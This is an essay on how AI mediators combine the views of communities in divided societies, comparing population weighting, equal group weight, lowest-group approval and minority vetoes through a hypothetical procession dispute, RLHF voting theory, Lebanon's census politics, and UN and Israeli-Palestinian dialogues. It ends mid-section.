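# Population Weighting, Minority Vetoes and Neutrality for AI Mediators in Divided Communities

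## What an AI mediator does, and how divided societies share power

An AI mediator is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that helps people who disagree understand one another's positions or reach an agreement. Governments and the United Nations already use such systems to sort large numbers of comments, and researchers have used them to draft statements for opposing groups to endorse. In most settings people disagree as individuals, and those who lose one argument may win the next, but where people vote and organise by religion or ethnicity, the same community can lose every time. A system that combines views in such a society gives each community some weight, even if its designers didn't think about it.

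In a hypothetical town, 60% of residents belong to community A, 30% to B and 10% to C. Every year A holds a procession that passes B's main place of worship, and B wants A to take another route. The obvious detour runs through the streets where most of C lives, and C objects. The town council asks an AI system for help.

### Four tasks

What the council should want from the system depends on the task it assigns. If it only wants to know how many residents would accept the detour, that is a factual question, and an accurate answer counts each resident once. A surveyor might interview a hundred people from each community to get a reliable figure for C, but would then have to weight the answers by the communities' population shares of 60%, 30% and 10% to get a figure for the whole town. That total can still mislead, because 60% support might mean that most people in every community agree, or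 that all of A agrees and nobody else does, so the council also needs the figures for each community.

Group size matters less when a resident asks the system whether A has a right to march. It does not affect how long the procession has used the street or what the law allows, and B's argument is no weaker because B is 30% of the town. If the answer gave each group space in proportion to its population, C would get about one sentence in ten, which may be too little to explain why C objects.

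A joint statement, which a mediator drafts for several communities to endorse together, raises a different problem. If C refuses to sign, the council has a statement from only A and B. That is a reason to require every community's consent, though doing so also lets C, a tenth of the town, hold out for better terms.

The effect of the weights is easiest to see when the system has to pick one draft from several. Suppose the first draft keeps the old route but stops the music near the place of worship, and 95% of A, 30% of B and 20% of C approve of it. The second alternates between the two routes from year to year, and 60% of A, 65% of B and 60% of C approve. If every resident counts equally, the first draft leads by 68% to 61.5%. If the drafts are compared by lowest-group approval, meaning the approval rate in the community that likes a statement least, the second leads by 60% to 20%.

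### Deeply divided societies and the permanent minority

This matters mainly if A, B and C are distinct communities rather than loose labels. In *Ethnic Power Sharing*, the political scientist Donald Horowitz (2014) calls a society severely divided when divisions of birth count for more in politics than others such as class, a few groups compete for power at the centre, and those groups have a history of antipathy. In *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, Arend Lijphart (2002) offers four tests that an observer could apply to the town: whether the communities can be identified exactly, whether their sizes can be stated, whether political, social and economic organisations follow the same boundaries, and whether the communal parties get about the same vote from one election to the next. Lijphart concedes that he never found a finer measure than sorting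 societies roughly into divided, semi-divided and undivided.

The last test explains why majority rule causes trouble. In an ordinary democracy, the losing side can win over some voters and take office at a later election. Horowitz (1993), in *Democracy in Divided Societies*, points out that this fails when both sides are groups that people are born into and each party draws support only from its own group. Majority rule then "permits domination, apparently in perpetuity". Proportional representation does not solve this, because a parliament that mirrors the voters has the same fixed majority. In the town, B and C can be permanent minorities even after fair elections, since they could unite on every issue and still lose 60 to 40.

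Horowitz places societies on a spectrum. Societies where the descendants of different groups have largely blended are at one end. Switzerland, Canada and Belgium are in the middle, because religion, class or region competes with ethnicity for people's loyalty. Northern Ireland and Sri Lanka are at the far end, and he warns against applying generalisations from the middle group to them.

### Power-sharing and its main critic

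Lijphart's answer to the permanent minority is power-sharing, which he also calls consociation. Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, describes a pattern with four elements:

- Joint government: representatives of all the important rival groups govern together. In the town, a committee with members from A, B and C would run the procession question.
- Group autonomy: each community runs as many of its own affairs as possible. A would decide the order of its own ceremony, and B its hours of worship.
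- Proportionality: communities receive seats and public appointments roughly in line with their size. If the town hired ten stewards for the day, six would come from A, three from B and one from C.
- Minority veto: a community can block a decision on the most vital matters, by formal right or by custom. B might use it against a route past its door.

These elements weight groups differently. Proportionality follows population, a veto can give 10% of the town the same blocking power as 60%, and autonomy removes some matters from the town-wide count. A council that wanted an AI system to "follow power-sharing" would have to say which element applied to which task.

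*The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights* cites the consociationalist argument for including every group, which is that groups unsure of their access to decisions tend to look for ways around the constitution. Lijphart lists eleven countries whose leaders adopted power-sharing, mostly under great tension, from Canada in 1840 through Lebanon in 1943 to South Africa in 1994. He finds that only the South Africans drew on an earlier example, and concludes that leaders facing civil strife kept reinventing power-sharing because it was the rational choice. This is decent evidence that the idea appeals to leaders in a crisis, but the list includes only leaders who adopted it, so we can't learn from it how often leaders in similar trouble rejected it.

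Horowitz, the main critic, looks for those missing cases. Of the 78 countries in the regions most prone to ethnic conflict that had at least one serious incident between 1980 and 2010, he finds that only about 20 reached any arrangement for sharing central power between ethnic groups. His count is generous, since one power-sharing device is enough to qualify, and it includes the type of arrangement he prefers, which rewards politicians for seeking votes outside their own community. He argues that the number is low because majorities want majority rule and minorities want guarantees against it, so majorities concede only when they are weak. Once the guarantees exist, he argues, each group can block the others on the questions the agreement was supposed to settle.

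Lijphart thinks critics greatly exaggerate the deadlock. He observes that power-sharing systems can change, since Austria and the Netherlands moved some way back towards majority government after the 1960s. But Belgium and Switzerland, where the divisions are linguistic, kept power sharing, and he suggests that societies with ethnic or linguistic divisions need it for longer. That partly supports Horowitz's worry about how to end it. The example town is a hard case for both men. Lijphart considers the absence of a majority group one of the two most important conditions for success, along with rough economic equality, and the town has a majority of 60%.

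The conflict of interest Horowitz describes also applies to an AI mediator. A has an obvious reason to ask for weighting by population, and B and C have an obvious reason to refuse. A developer who picks a default weighting therefore takes a position on part of the dispute.

### What preference training does to disagreement

Some of that default is set before the council types anything. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then trains it further on human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers by how well people are likely to rate them. The developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds so its answers score higher. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback.

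Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that the method assumes an "average" human preference and treats variation between people as noise. In the town, this could produce unrepresentative answers even if the raters mirrored the population. Suppose everyone in A prefers an answer that defends the procession, and everyone in B and C prefers one that defends the worshippers. The first answer wins 60% of comparisons. A standard reward model turns those odds into a difference in score of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model gave each answer half the time, the trained model would give the majority's answer 60% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, and about 98% of the time with a weight of 0.1.

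The roadmap reports some early evidence of narrowing. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of additional training, using survey questions that people in several countries had answered. They measured the gap between the model's spread of answers and the public's on a scale where 0 means identical. For the American public, the gap grew from 0.37 to 0.53 for a mid-sized Llama 2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. These models are old and were compared with whole nations, so the results don't show how current systems treat rival communities within one town. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) still describes training on combined preferences as liable to build in one consensus set of values.

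### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people whose values differ. The roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues defines it in three ways, and later work has kept these definitions.

A model has *Overton pluralism* if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant numbers of people agree with it. This approach suits the resident who asks about the right to march, but it is difficult to decide which answers to include. One method the roadmap proposes is to poll people and set a minimum level of support. A 15% threshold would exclude an objection that only C holds, while a very low threshold could give a baseless claim the same standing as a serious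 one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives directly, whereas an earlier method combined the output of separate community-specific models.

*Steerable pluralism* means that a model can faithfully adopt a viewpoint on request. The council could ask for the strongest case that B's worshippers would make, then ask for A's. Somebody still has to decide which viewpoints to include. B presumably has members who like the procession, so a label as broad as "community B" invites stereotypes.

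Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If a hundred people asked our system about the route, about sixty would get A's typical answer, assuming everyone within each community agreed. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to inform a resident who asks once and gets one view by chance. The target distribution also depends on whether the reference population is the town's residents, the whole country or the members of one faith.

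*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats that last difficulty as a separate question. It covers both how a system responds to disagreement and whose judgments define success, whether everyone's, a country's or a subgroup's. A summary could satisfy the town as a whole and still seem wrong to most of C.

None of the three definitions determines which draft the council should choose. For that choice, the roadmap uses a formula that combines the ratings of a "jury" of people. A designer can change one number in the formula to move from the average rating to the rating of the least satisfied juror. If the jurors are communities instead of individuals, using the least satisfied juror's rating resembles lowest-group approval.

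### Where such tools are in use

Most civic uses involve ordinary political disagreement. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) lists Taiwan's vTaiwan process; Polis, which maps clusters of opinion; and Engaged California, which began with rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Weinberg sees gains in scale but warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views, overstate agreement, and adopt the framing of majority-language speakers. In a deeply divided society, the people with uncommon views may also be the minority-language speakers, so these errors could fall on the same community.

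The United Nations has used these tools closer to armed conflict. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, report that the UN has run more than 60 online dialogues since 2020, including in Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon and Libya, on a commercial platform called Remesh. Participants join through a link and give some demographic details. A moderator poses an open question, each person writes a reply, and everyone votes on a sample of other people's replies. Software then estimates how each person would have voted on the replies they didn't see, and calculates how many people in each group agree with each statement. A session usually takes between 15 minutes and an hour.

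Estimates for small groups should be treated with some caution. If C supplies only a few dozen participants, its approval rate is based on few real votes and many predicted ones, and Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the software may wrongly predict low agreement in a subgroup. They also note that most studies of these methods were done in laboratories or low-stakes settings. Their own project not only described opinion but also produced joint statements with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine also drafts group statements.

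The UN's dialogues mostly serve the first of the council's four tasks. *Digital Dialogues*, from the Innovation Cell of the UN's political department (DPPA), describes them as consultations with up to 1,000 people in their own languages and dialects, which help senior officials find areas of consensus on matters such as ceasefires. The department was still presenting Remesh to trainees from Central Asia and Afghanistan in May 2026, according to the UN's preventive diplomacy centre for the region (UNRCCA, 2026). The session used Libya as a case study and stressed human oversight to protect cultural sensitivity and political neutrality.

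Libya also shows that online consultation is still far removed from decision-making. A UN-backed Structured Dialogue of about 120 Libyans ended in June 2026 with non-binding recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Libya's Structured Dialogue concludes* (2026). Alongside the dialogue, the UN mission in Libya, UNSMIL, reached 10,451 people by its own count through virtual dialogues and online surveys. In late October, according to DPPA's *Today's top news* (2026), a much smaller group of Libyans was meeting in London to review how to carry out an agreement of 30 August and was still working on the conditions for elections.

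## Weighting views by population

Population weighting is the simplest way to combine the views of a divided town, or of a country in a UN dialogue. It counts every person once, so each community has influence, or space in a summary, in proportion to its share of the population. In the procession dispute, A would have 60%, B 30% and C 10%.

### The headcount argument

The argument for this rule is that each person counts equally and a mediator should reflect the community as it is, so each group's views should have weight in proportion to its size.

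Even people who want strong protection for minorities tend to accept the first premise. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) defends vetoes on certain conditions, but grants that if a minority's view prevails over a majority's, the minority's votes have counted for more, which violates political equality. But "counting equally" can mean casting the same number of votes or having the same influence on the decision, a distinction drawn in *Majority Rule* (2014). A resident of C could have an equal vote in every election for fifty years and never affect a result.

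The conclusion also moves from counting people to weighting communities, which can give a different result. Suppose A makes up 60% of the town, 55% of A wants the old route, and everybody else in town opposes it. Only 33% of the town supports the old route, so it loses if people are counted individually. But if an AI system first works out what A as a whole prefers and then gives that view A's full 60%, the old route wins. A system that writes one paragraph per community and weights the paragraphs by population could easily make this mistake. Someone who accepts the first premise should therefore count individuals, and use the communities only to report who agrees with whom.

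The second premise is easiest to accept when the mediator is describing opinion. A summary can reflect that 60% of a town prefers one route for the procession and 30% prefers another, but the procession can follow only one route.

### A share of voice and a share of power

A community's share of voice can differ from its share of power. Voice is space in a summary, time to speak or seats in an assembly, all of which can be divided in proportion to population. Power is the ability to change what the group decides. If the town elects a council of one hundred by proportional representation, C gets ten seats, which is a fair share of voice. But if A's sixty councillors vote together, they win every majority vote, so A has all of the power.

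Lijphart (2012), in *The Consensus Model of Democracy*, describes two conditions that can make majority rule acceptable to the losers. Either the parties alternate in office, or their policies are close enough that the winners serve the losers' interests reasonably well. Lijphart thinks the second condition made the British Labour Party's eighteen years in opposition, from 1979 to 1997, compatible with democracy. He argues that neither condition is likely to hold in societies with sharp communal divisions. In Northern Ireland, his example, the Unionist party represented the Protestant majority, and it won every election and formed every government between 1921 and 1972. Catholic protests in the late 1960s grew into a civil war. One case can't show that permanent exclusion usually leads to violence, but fifty-one years of exclusion is too long to attribute to chance.

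Proportional seats do not solve this problem, so Lijphart adds minority vetoes, as *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures* (Haymond, 2020) explains. Lijphart expects a minority to find defeat on a vital interest unacceptable, and its leaders may then stop cooperating with the other groups.

Votes in proportion to population don't produce power in proportion to population, even when no community has a majority. Suppose three communities make up 45%, 35% and 20% of the population, and each votes as a bloc. Any two could outvote the third, so all three would have equal power, although the largest is more than twice the size of the smallest. Under simple majority rule with three blocs, either one bloc has all the power or all three have equal power, unless a bloc has exactly half the votes. No voting weights would give A, B and C power in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1 on a single yes-or-no question.

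Groups can share power proportionally when there are several similar things to divide. *The Principles of Majority and Proportionality* (Steiner, 1971) describes a proportional model in which all groups influence a decision in proportion to their size. Steiner finds the model easiest to apply to things people regard as equivalent, such as parliamentary seats or the seven places in the Swiss government. Lijphart recounts that from 1959 to 2003, three Swiss parties that each held about a quarter of the lower house had two of those places apiece, and a fourth party with about an eighth had one. Steiner finds the model hardest to apply to a single office, such as a presidency, and a single procession presents the same difficulty.

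### What preference training counts

Training a language model on pooled human preferences does not by itself make the model represent the raters' views proportionally. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts its explanation from the fact that standard training from human feedback ranks answers by a Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it. With three options, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place none.

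Suppose that in the town, everyone in A ranks the old route first, the detour second and no procession last. Everyone in B ranks the detour first, no procession second and the old route last. Everyone in C prefers no procession, would tolerate the old route, and likes the detour least. The table gives each option's average points per resident and its share of the vote in its worst head-to-head contest.

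| Option | First choice of | Borda points | Worst head-to-head result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old route | A (60%) | 1.3 | 60%, against no procession |
| Detour | B (30%) | 1.2 | 30%, against the old route |
| No procession | C (10%) | 0.5 | 10%, against the detour |

Raters in preference training choose between answers rather than assigning points, but their choices add up to Borda points. An option's Borda points equal the sum of its shares of support in head-to-head contests with each of the other options. The old route gets 70% against the detour and 60% against no procession, for a total of 1.3. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a version that is easy to calculate from a training dataset, in which an answer's score is the number of comparisons it won divided by the number it entered.

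In the reward model, the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other, and training adjusts the scores to fit the data as well as possible. Kim and colleagues prove that at the best fit, an answer's total predicted wins over all its rivals equal its actual total. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank answers by total wins, which is the Borda order. The proof assumes that every pair of answers has the same weight and that each answer can have its own score. But real reward models have to calculate scores from features of the text, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual ways of fitting them then fail basic tests from voting theory.

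A Borda count doesn't always follow the majority either. If C dropped its objection to the detour and adopted B's ranking, the detour would have 1.4 points and the old route 1.2, although 60% of the town would still prefer the old route. The third option helps B and C because it lets them rank the old route below something that hardly anybody wants. So a developer can't defend standard training by saying that it gives the majority what it wants or that it gives each group its share.

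The second stage of training makes the result more lopsided. Without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy is to give the top answer every time. In an example from Kim and colleagues, just over half of the raters prefer one of two answers. The trained model always gives that answer, and if a few raters change sides, it always gives the other one instead. Nash learning, an alternative method that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in head-to-head comparisons, does the same. The penalty reduces the effect, but developers choose its strength for other reasons, so any match with the town's 60, 30 and 10 would be a coincidence.

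### A lottery over first choices

Kim and colleagues propose two requirements for a proportional system. They define a group as everyone who shares a first choice. In the example, these groups happen to be the same as A, B and C.

The first is *population-proportional alignment*. It requires that the probability of the system giving a group's favourite answer, divided by the group's share of the population, be at least some positive number α for every group. An α of 1 means that every group gets exactly its share. If the system chose the old route half the time, the detour 35% of the time and no procession 15% of the time, A would have the lowest ratio, 50 divided by 60, so α would be about 0.83. Standard training without a penalty gives B and C nothing, so α is 0.

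The second, *population-bounded manipulability*, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If a group with population share w lies about its rankings, the probability of its favourite answer must stay at or below γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Only a group that makes up the whole population can then be certain of getting its way. Kim and colleagues show how easily a Borda count fails this test. In their example, groups with 30%, 45% and 25% of the population each have a different favourite, and the first group's favourite beats the second's by 1.3 points to 1.2. If the second group pretends to like the first group's favourite least instead of second best, that option drops to 0.85 points. The second group's favourite then wins with 1.2 points, so a group with 45% of the population is certain to get its way.

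A simple method called *random dictatorship* fully meets both requirements. The system picks one person at random and adopts that person's first choice. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) formally defines an option's probability as the number of people who rank it first divided by the total number of people. The old route would have a 60% chance, the detour 30% and no procession 10%. Nobody has a reason to lie, since naming a different favourite only lowers the chance that their real one is chosen.

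Random dictatorship requires people's first choices, though, and preference data usually consists of comparisons between two answers. Kim and colleagues prove that such data isn't enough, using two imaginary populations. In the first, a third of people rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 1, 3, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. In the second, two thirds have the order 1, 2, 3 and one third the reverse. In both populations, two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two thirds prefer 2 to 3. A system given only these results can't tell the populations apart. But random dictatorship would give answer 2 a one-third chance of being chosen in the first population and no chance in the second, where nobody ranks it first.

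Their algorithm instead makes a cautious estimate of each answer's share of first choices. People vote for their favourite answer in every comparison, so an answer's share can't exceed its worst head-to-head result. The algorithm finds this upper limit for each answer and sets the probabilities in proportion to the limits. In the procession example, the limits are 60%, 30% and 10%, which add up to 100%, so the algorithm matches random dictatorship exactly. With the two imaginary populations, the limits are two thirds, one third and one third, which become probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. In either population, the worst-treated group gets three quarters of its share.

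The guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. Kim and colleagues show that no method limited to pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of answers. With twenty answers, that is a tenth of its share. The protection against lying is also loose in the worst case. A group with 10% of the population could in theory raise its favourite's chance of being chosen to as much as 55%. The actual limit depends on how everyone else votes, and in the procession example C couldn't get above 10%.

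The method has a practical advantage in divided societies because raters never have to say which community they belong to. But without that information, the algorithm cannot tell whether a community as a whole is getting its share. If some of B's members like the old route, for example, it puts them in a group with A.

Kim and colleagues prove that a developer also can't make a system proportional if it always selects an option that beats every other one. In the town, the old route beats the detour by 70 to 30 and having no procession by 60 to 40, so a system that always selects such an option would pick the old route every time and leave nothing for the other groups. Kim and colleagues add a setting, β, that moves between the two aims. At zero the algorithm is as proportional as it can be, and at very high values it always picks the answer with the best worst-case result.

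The experiments confirm this trade-off. In the first, Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and measured how often people would prefer the system's pick to a random film. Standard training scored 78% and Nash learning 77%, but both had an α of 0, so the fans of at least one film got nothing. The new algorithm scored 60% with an α of 0.49 at its most proportional setting, and matched standard training's 78% once α fell to 0. The new algorithm also reduced the benefit of lying. On average, lying raised the chance that a group's favourite was picked by about 6 percentage points under standard training, and by less than a tenth of a point under the new algorithm with β at 1.

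The results with a language model were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer questions about favourite colours for 1,000 simulated raters. They compared their method with direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut that skips the separate reward model. α was 0.09 with their method and 0 with direct preference optimisation, so the worst-served colour still got less than a tenth of its share. In two further tests, they split simulated raters 80 to 20 by the kind of answer they preferred. α rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when the split was between friendly and unfriendly answers, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when it was between answers for schoolchildren and answers for PhD students. The colour and style preferences were artificial and none of the tests involved communal politics, so the results mainly show that the method runs on a language model. Kim and colleagues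 call them initial evidence.

### When the choice can't be divided

If thousands of people ask a system to recommend a film, a 10% probability is a share of the recommendations, and a group with unusual taste gets something it likes one time in ten. But the council has only one procession this summer, so a 10% chance means that C will probably get nothing and might get everything.

The second possibility is more worrying. Suppose the council is making a permanent decision and C's first choice is to ban the procession. Random dictatorship would give the ban a one-in-ten chance, even if everyone in A regarded it as an attack on their religion. The same would be true if a tenth of the town wanted to close B's place of worship. Because the lottery uses only first choices, how much the other 90% would suffer has no effect on the odds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of proportionality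 ignores everything below the top of each person's ranking, and they leave the rest for future work. Their basic efficiency requirement doesn't rule out the ban either, because it excludes an option only if everyone prefers the same alternative, and C likes the ban best.

A lottery that is fair in principle can also produce unfair results. If the council held a new draw every year for ten years, C's choice would still have about a 35% chance of never coming up. Rotation, which Steiner calls proportionality over time, avoids that. In a ten-year cycle the town could use the old route six times, use the detour three times and have no procession once. Everybody could plan ahead, and each year's losers would know when their turn was coming. Still, rotation guarantees that each community will face the outcome it likes least, and it can't be applied to irreversible decisions, such as demolishing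 a shrine.

Steiner's other suggestion is compensation, where a group that loses one decision gets preference in another. The council could give A its route and B the new community centre. This works if B sees the two as comparable. If B thinks the route past its door is a matter of religious dignity, offering it a building may make things worse. An AI system could help by asking each community to rank many issues at once and looking for trades, but it would have to let communities say which issues they won't trade.

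For these reasons, a mediator that has to choose one draft or one route shouldn't use a population-weighted lottery unless all the communities could live with every option in the draw. That condition, which doesn't depend on population shares, provides most of the protection for minorities.

### Lebanon and the politics of counting

Population weighting also needs a count of the population. In Lebanon, where state power is allocated by religious community, it became too dangerous to hold another count.

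Lebanon's last census was in 1932, under French rule. It recorded 861,399 Lebanese, including people living abroad, according to Country Studies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lebanon's Challenge* puts the Christian share at a slight majority. Politicians used these results to divide parliamentary seats between Christians and Muslims in a 6 to 5 ratio. An electoral law of 1960 gave Christians 54 of the 99 seats and Muslims, including the Druze, 45, according to FPRI (2016). This was ordinary population weighting, which was probably close to accurate when it began, and it gave a slight majority of people a majority of the votes in parliament.

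The ratio then stayed the same as the population changed. New Statesman (2008) estimated that Christians made up a little under 40% of the population, after decades of emigration and differences in birth rates. The exact share was unknown because governments had deliberately avoided a new census. Country Studies attributes this to fear among Christians, especially the Maronites, that they would lose their privileges if a count showed a Muslim majority. The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* reports that there had still been no new census nearly nine decades after the first.

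The Taif Accord of 1989, which ended the civil war that began in 1975, enlarged parliament to 108 seats and gave Christians and Muslims 54 each. Christians kept every seat they had under the 1960 law, and Muslims gained nine. Because the split no longer depended on population, the negotiators did not have to settle which side was more numerous. On the 2008 estimate, an equal split gives Christians about one and a half times as many seats per person as Muslims. The old ratio would have given them about 1.8 times as many, so parity brought Lebanon closer to population weighting even though the negotiators had abandoned it as a principle.

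Lebanon's dispute was about power, and a new census would have inflamed it too, so the missing census should not be blamed for the war. But Lebanon's experience shows that a formula based on population gives each community a stake in the data. A shrinking community wants to keep the old figures, while a growing one wants a new count. Communities can also disagree about who belongs to the population, as in Lebanon, where the census takers had to decide whether to count emigrants.

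Politicians can also change the weights without altering the census. Horowitz describes how the Malay partner in a multi-ethnic coalition in Malaysia gained influence over constituency boundaries. Although each voter still had one vote, more and more Chinese voters ended up in large districts where their votes elected fewer candidates.

An AI mediator that weights comments by population would face the same disputes, because somebody has to supply the population figures. In a country like Lebanon, choosing them would be a political act. Weighting by the number of participants instead would reward whichever community is better at getting its members online. A developer could reduce the damage by publishing the figures, showing how the result changes under other plausible estimates, and letting the communities agree on a figure before they know which options it favours. If a two-point change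 in C's share reverses the recommendation, the mediator should tell everyone.

### Where population weighting holds

Still, population weighting has an advantage over every other rule, because its supporters don't have to explain to a resident of A why a neighbour in C should count for more. If the three communities had equal weight, each person in C would count six times as much as each person in A. Lijphart (2012) himself accepts that majority rule is better than minority rule, though he treats it as a minimum requirement, to be improved by seeking larger majorities.

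A mathematical argument also supports weighting by population, and it is strongest in the societies where headcounts cause the most trouble. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Maaser and Napel, 2015) examines what voting weights the delegates of different-sized groups should have if every individual is to have equal influence. If people's opinions don't depend on their group, weights should be proportional to the square root of group size. In the town, that would give A about 47%, B 33% and C 19%, and A would lose its majority. But Maaser and Napel find that once opinion divides along group lines, fair weights move quickly towards simple proportionality.

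However, the version of proportionality they arrive at concerns a group's power, not its voice. It uses the Shapley value, which measures how often each group's vote tips the decision. In the town, A's vote tips every decision, so its Shapley value is 100%. Giving A 60% of the votes therefore gives it all the influence, while the argument supports something closer to 60%.

Another reason to weight views by population is that a mediator needs the majority's cooperation too. Horowitz reports that majorities have been more discontented than minorities with power-sharing in Northern Ireland, Belgium, Bosnia and Burundi, and that Greek Cypriots overthrew a power-sharing arrangement in 1963. If A thought an AI system was discounting its members, it could stop using the system, and as the majority it may have other ways to get what it wants.

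For the council, population weights are suitable for a survey of residents or a forecast of a referendum, but not for deciding how much space each argument gets. They are a reasonable default for sharing out many similar things, such as stewards' jobs, speaking slots or committee places, though a small community may need a guaranteed minimum so that rounding doesn't leave it with none. They can also set how many turns each community gets in a rotation that everyone has accepted. But they should not settle a single, irreversible decision on a matter that one community regards as vital, because a community with 60% of the people would then have complete control of the outcome.

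## Giving each community equal weight

Equal group weight gives each community the same influence, whatever its size. A mediator can apply it in several ways, which can favour different outcomes.

Let a(s, G) be the share of community G that approves of statement s. Population weighting averages these shares in proportion to each community's size. To give k communities equal weight, the mediator takes a plain average instead:

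E(s) = [a(s, G₁) + a(s, G₂) + … + a(s, Gₖ)] / k

For lowest-group approval, it keeps only the worst figure:

L(s) = min{a(s, G₁), a(s, G₂), …, a(s, Gₖ)}

With the average, high approval in one community can make up for low approval in another. With the minimum it can't.

### Three drafts for the town

Suppose the council now has three drafts about the procession. P keeps the old route and adds stewards. Q moves the procession to the edge of town, away from B's place of worship and C's streets. R alternates between those two routes from year to year.

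| Draft | A (60%) | B (30%) | C (10%) | Weighted by population | Equal average | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 20% | 30% | 66% | 48.3% | 20% |
| Q | 30% | 75% | 80% | 48.5% | 61.7% | 30% |
| R | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

P wins if the council weights approval by population, Q wins if it weights each community equally, and R wins if it compares the options by their lowest approval in any community. The council should be worried if Q wins, because fewer than half of the town's residents approve of Q. R is nobody's favourite, and 45% of each community doesn't approve of it.

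The council could also set a minimum, such as 50% approval in every community. Only R passes. Without R, nothing would pass, so a mediator following this rule has to be good at writing drafts as well as comparing them.

Requiring minimum support in every community also avoids the kind of trouble Lebanon has had over population figures. If at least half of each community approves of a draft, at least half of the town does too, whatever the communities' sizes. R has 55% support whether A makes up 60% of the town or 40%, so nobody needs a census to check the result.

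However, ranking drafts by their lowest approval can favor a less popular draft. Suppose 80% of A, 52% of B and 51% of C approve of a fourth draft. It passes the 50% test and has the support of almost 69% of the town, but R still ranks above it because R's lowest approval is 55% and the fourth draft's is 51%. By choosing R, the council would lose 25 points of approval in A to gain three in B and four in C. The council could instead use the 50% minimum only to rule drafts out, then choose the most popular of those that remain.

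Ranking by the minimum also rewards exaggeration. If everyone in C pretended to reject P and R, both would fall to zero and Q would win with 30%. A could get P in the same way by pretending to reject Q and R. If all three communities did this, every draft would score zero. A secret ballot makes it harder for leaders to enforce this strategy, but doesn't remove the incentive.

### The Israeli-Palestinian dialogue

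Konya and colleagues gave each group equal weight in a wartime dialogue among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which they ran from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society organisations. They expected more participants from some sides than others and didn't want to turn people away to balance the numbers. They also needed to show each side that the other couldn't skew the results.

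The organisers held three separate rounds before bringing everyone together. Israeli Jews went first, followed by Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and then Palestinian citizens of Israel, whom the organisers treated as a third side. The organisers chose Israeli Jews to start because of the imbalance of power, since the first group had to take part without reassuring results from the others.

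In the separate rounds, participants described their values, their hopes for the future and their red lines, which were acts or statements they considered unacceptable and that might end the dialogue. Each side listed lines it would not cross itself and lines it would not accept the other side crossing. The lists from Israeli Jews and from Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza were compatible. For each of the three main limits one side set for the other, the other side had already set a related limit for itself. For example, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had already ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians.

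The participants' votes showed that Israeli Jews objected to any justification of the attack of October 7th. Some people involved in reviewing the results feared that this red line would prevent anyone from discussing why the attack happened. A small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders discussed the problem and agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line, but explaining its causes would not.

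Each round had four steps:

1. Participants held an anonymous dialogue on Remesh, the platform the UN uses, with the same mix of open questions, votes and predicted votes.
2. The team selected answers with high lowest-group approval. It added answers that did well on a second test, borrowed from the social network X, in case a wrong prediction about one small subgroup had excluded a good answer.
3. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series listed the distinct ideas in these answers and wrote a short statement for each, keeping participants' own words where it could. Language experts checked the drafts, and a group with members from all sides had to consider them fair.
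4. Participants rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements. The team used no AI predictions in this final vote.

Israeli and Palestinian representatives also worked together to check for bias in the questions before participants saw them, the statements before the final vote, and the results afterwards. The team also asked native speakers to compare sets of statements without knowing how the model had produced them, and they always preferred those produced with instructions and examples in their own language.

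### Equal-power measures

The organisers needed these precautions because Israeli Jews could have outvoted everybody else in an ordinary count of the final vote. Konya and colleagues report that 50 Israeli Jews, 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 7 Palestinian citizens of Israel voted on all the published joint statements, so 70% of the voters were Israeli Jews.

The team used three measures that don't change with the number of voters on each side. The first was lowest-group approval, where approval meant agreeing or strongly agreeing.

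The second was an equal-power version of the Dowdall score. A statement earns one point from each voter who ranks it first, half a point from each who ranks it second, a third of a point for third place, and so on. The team averaged the scores within each side and then averaged the three results.

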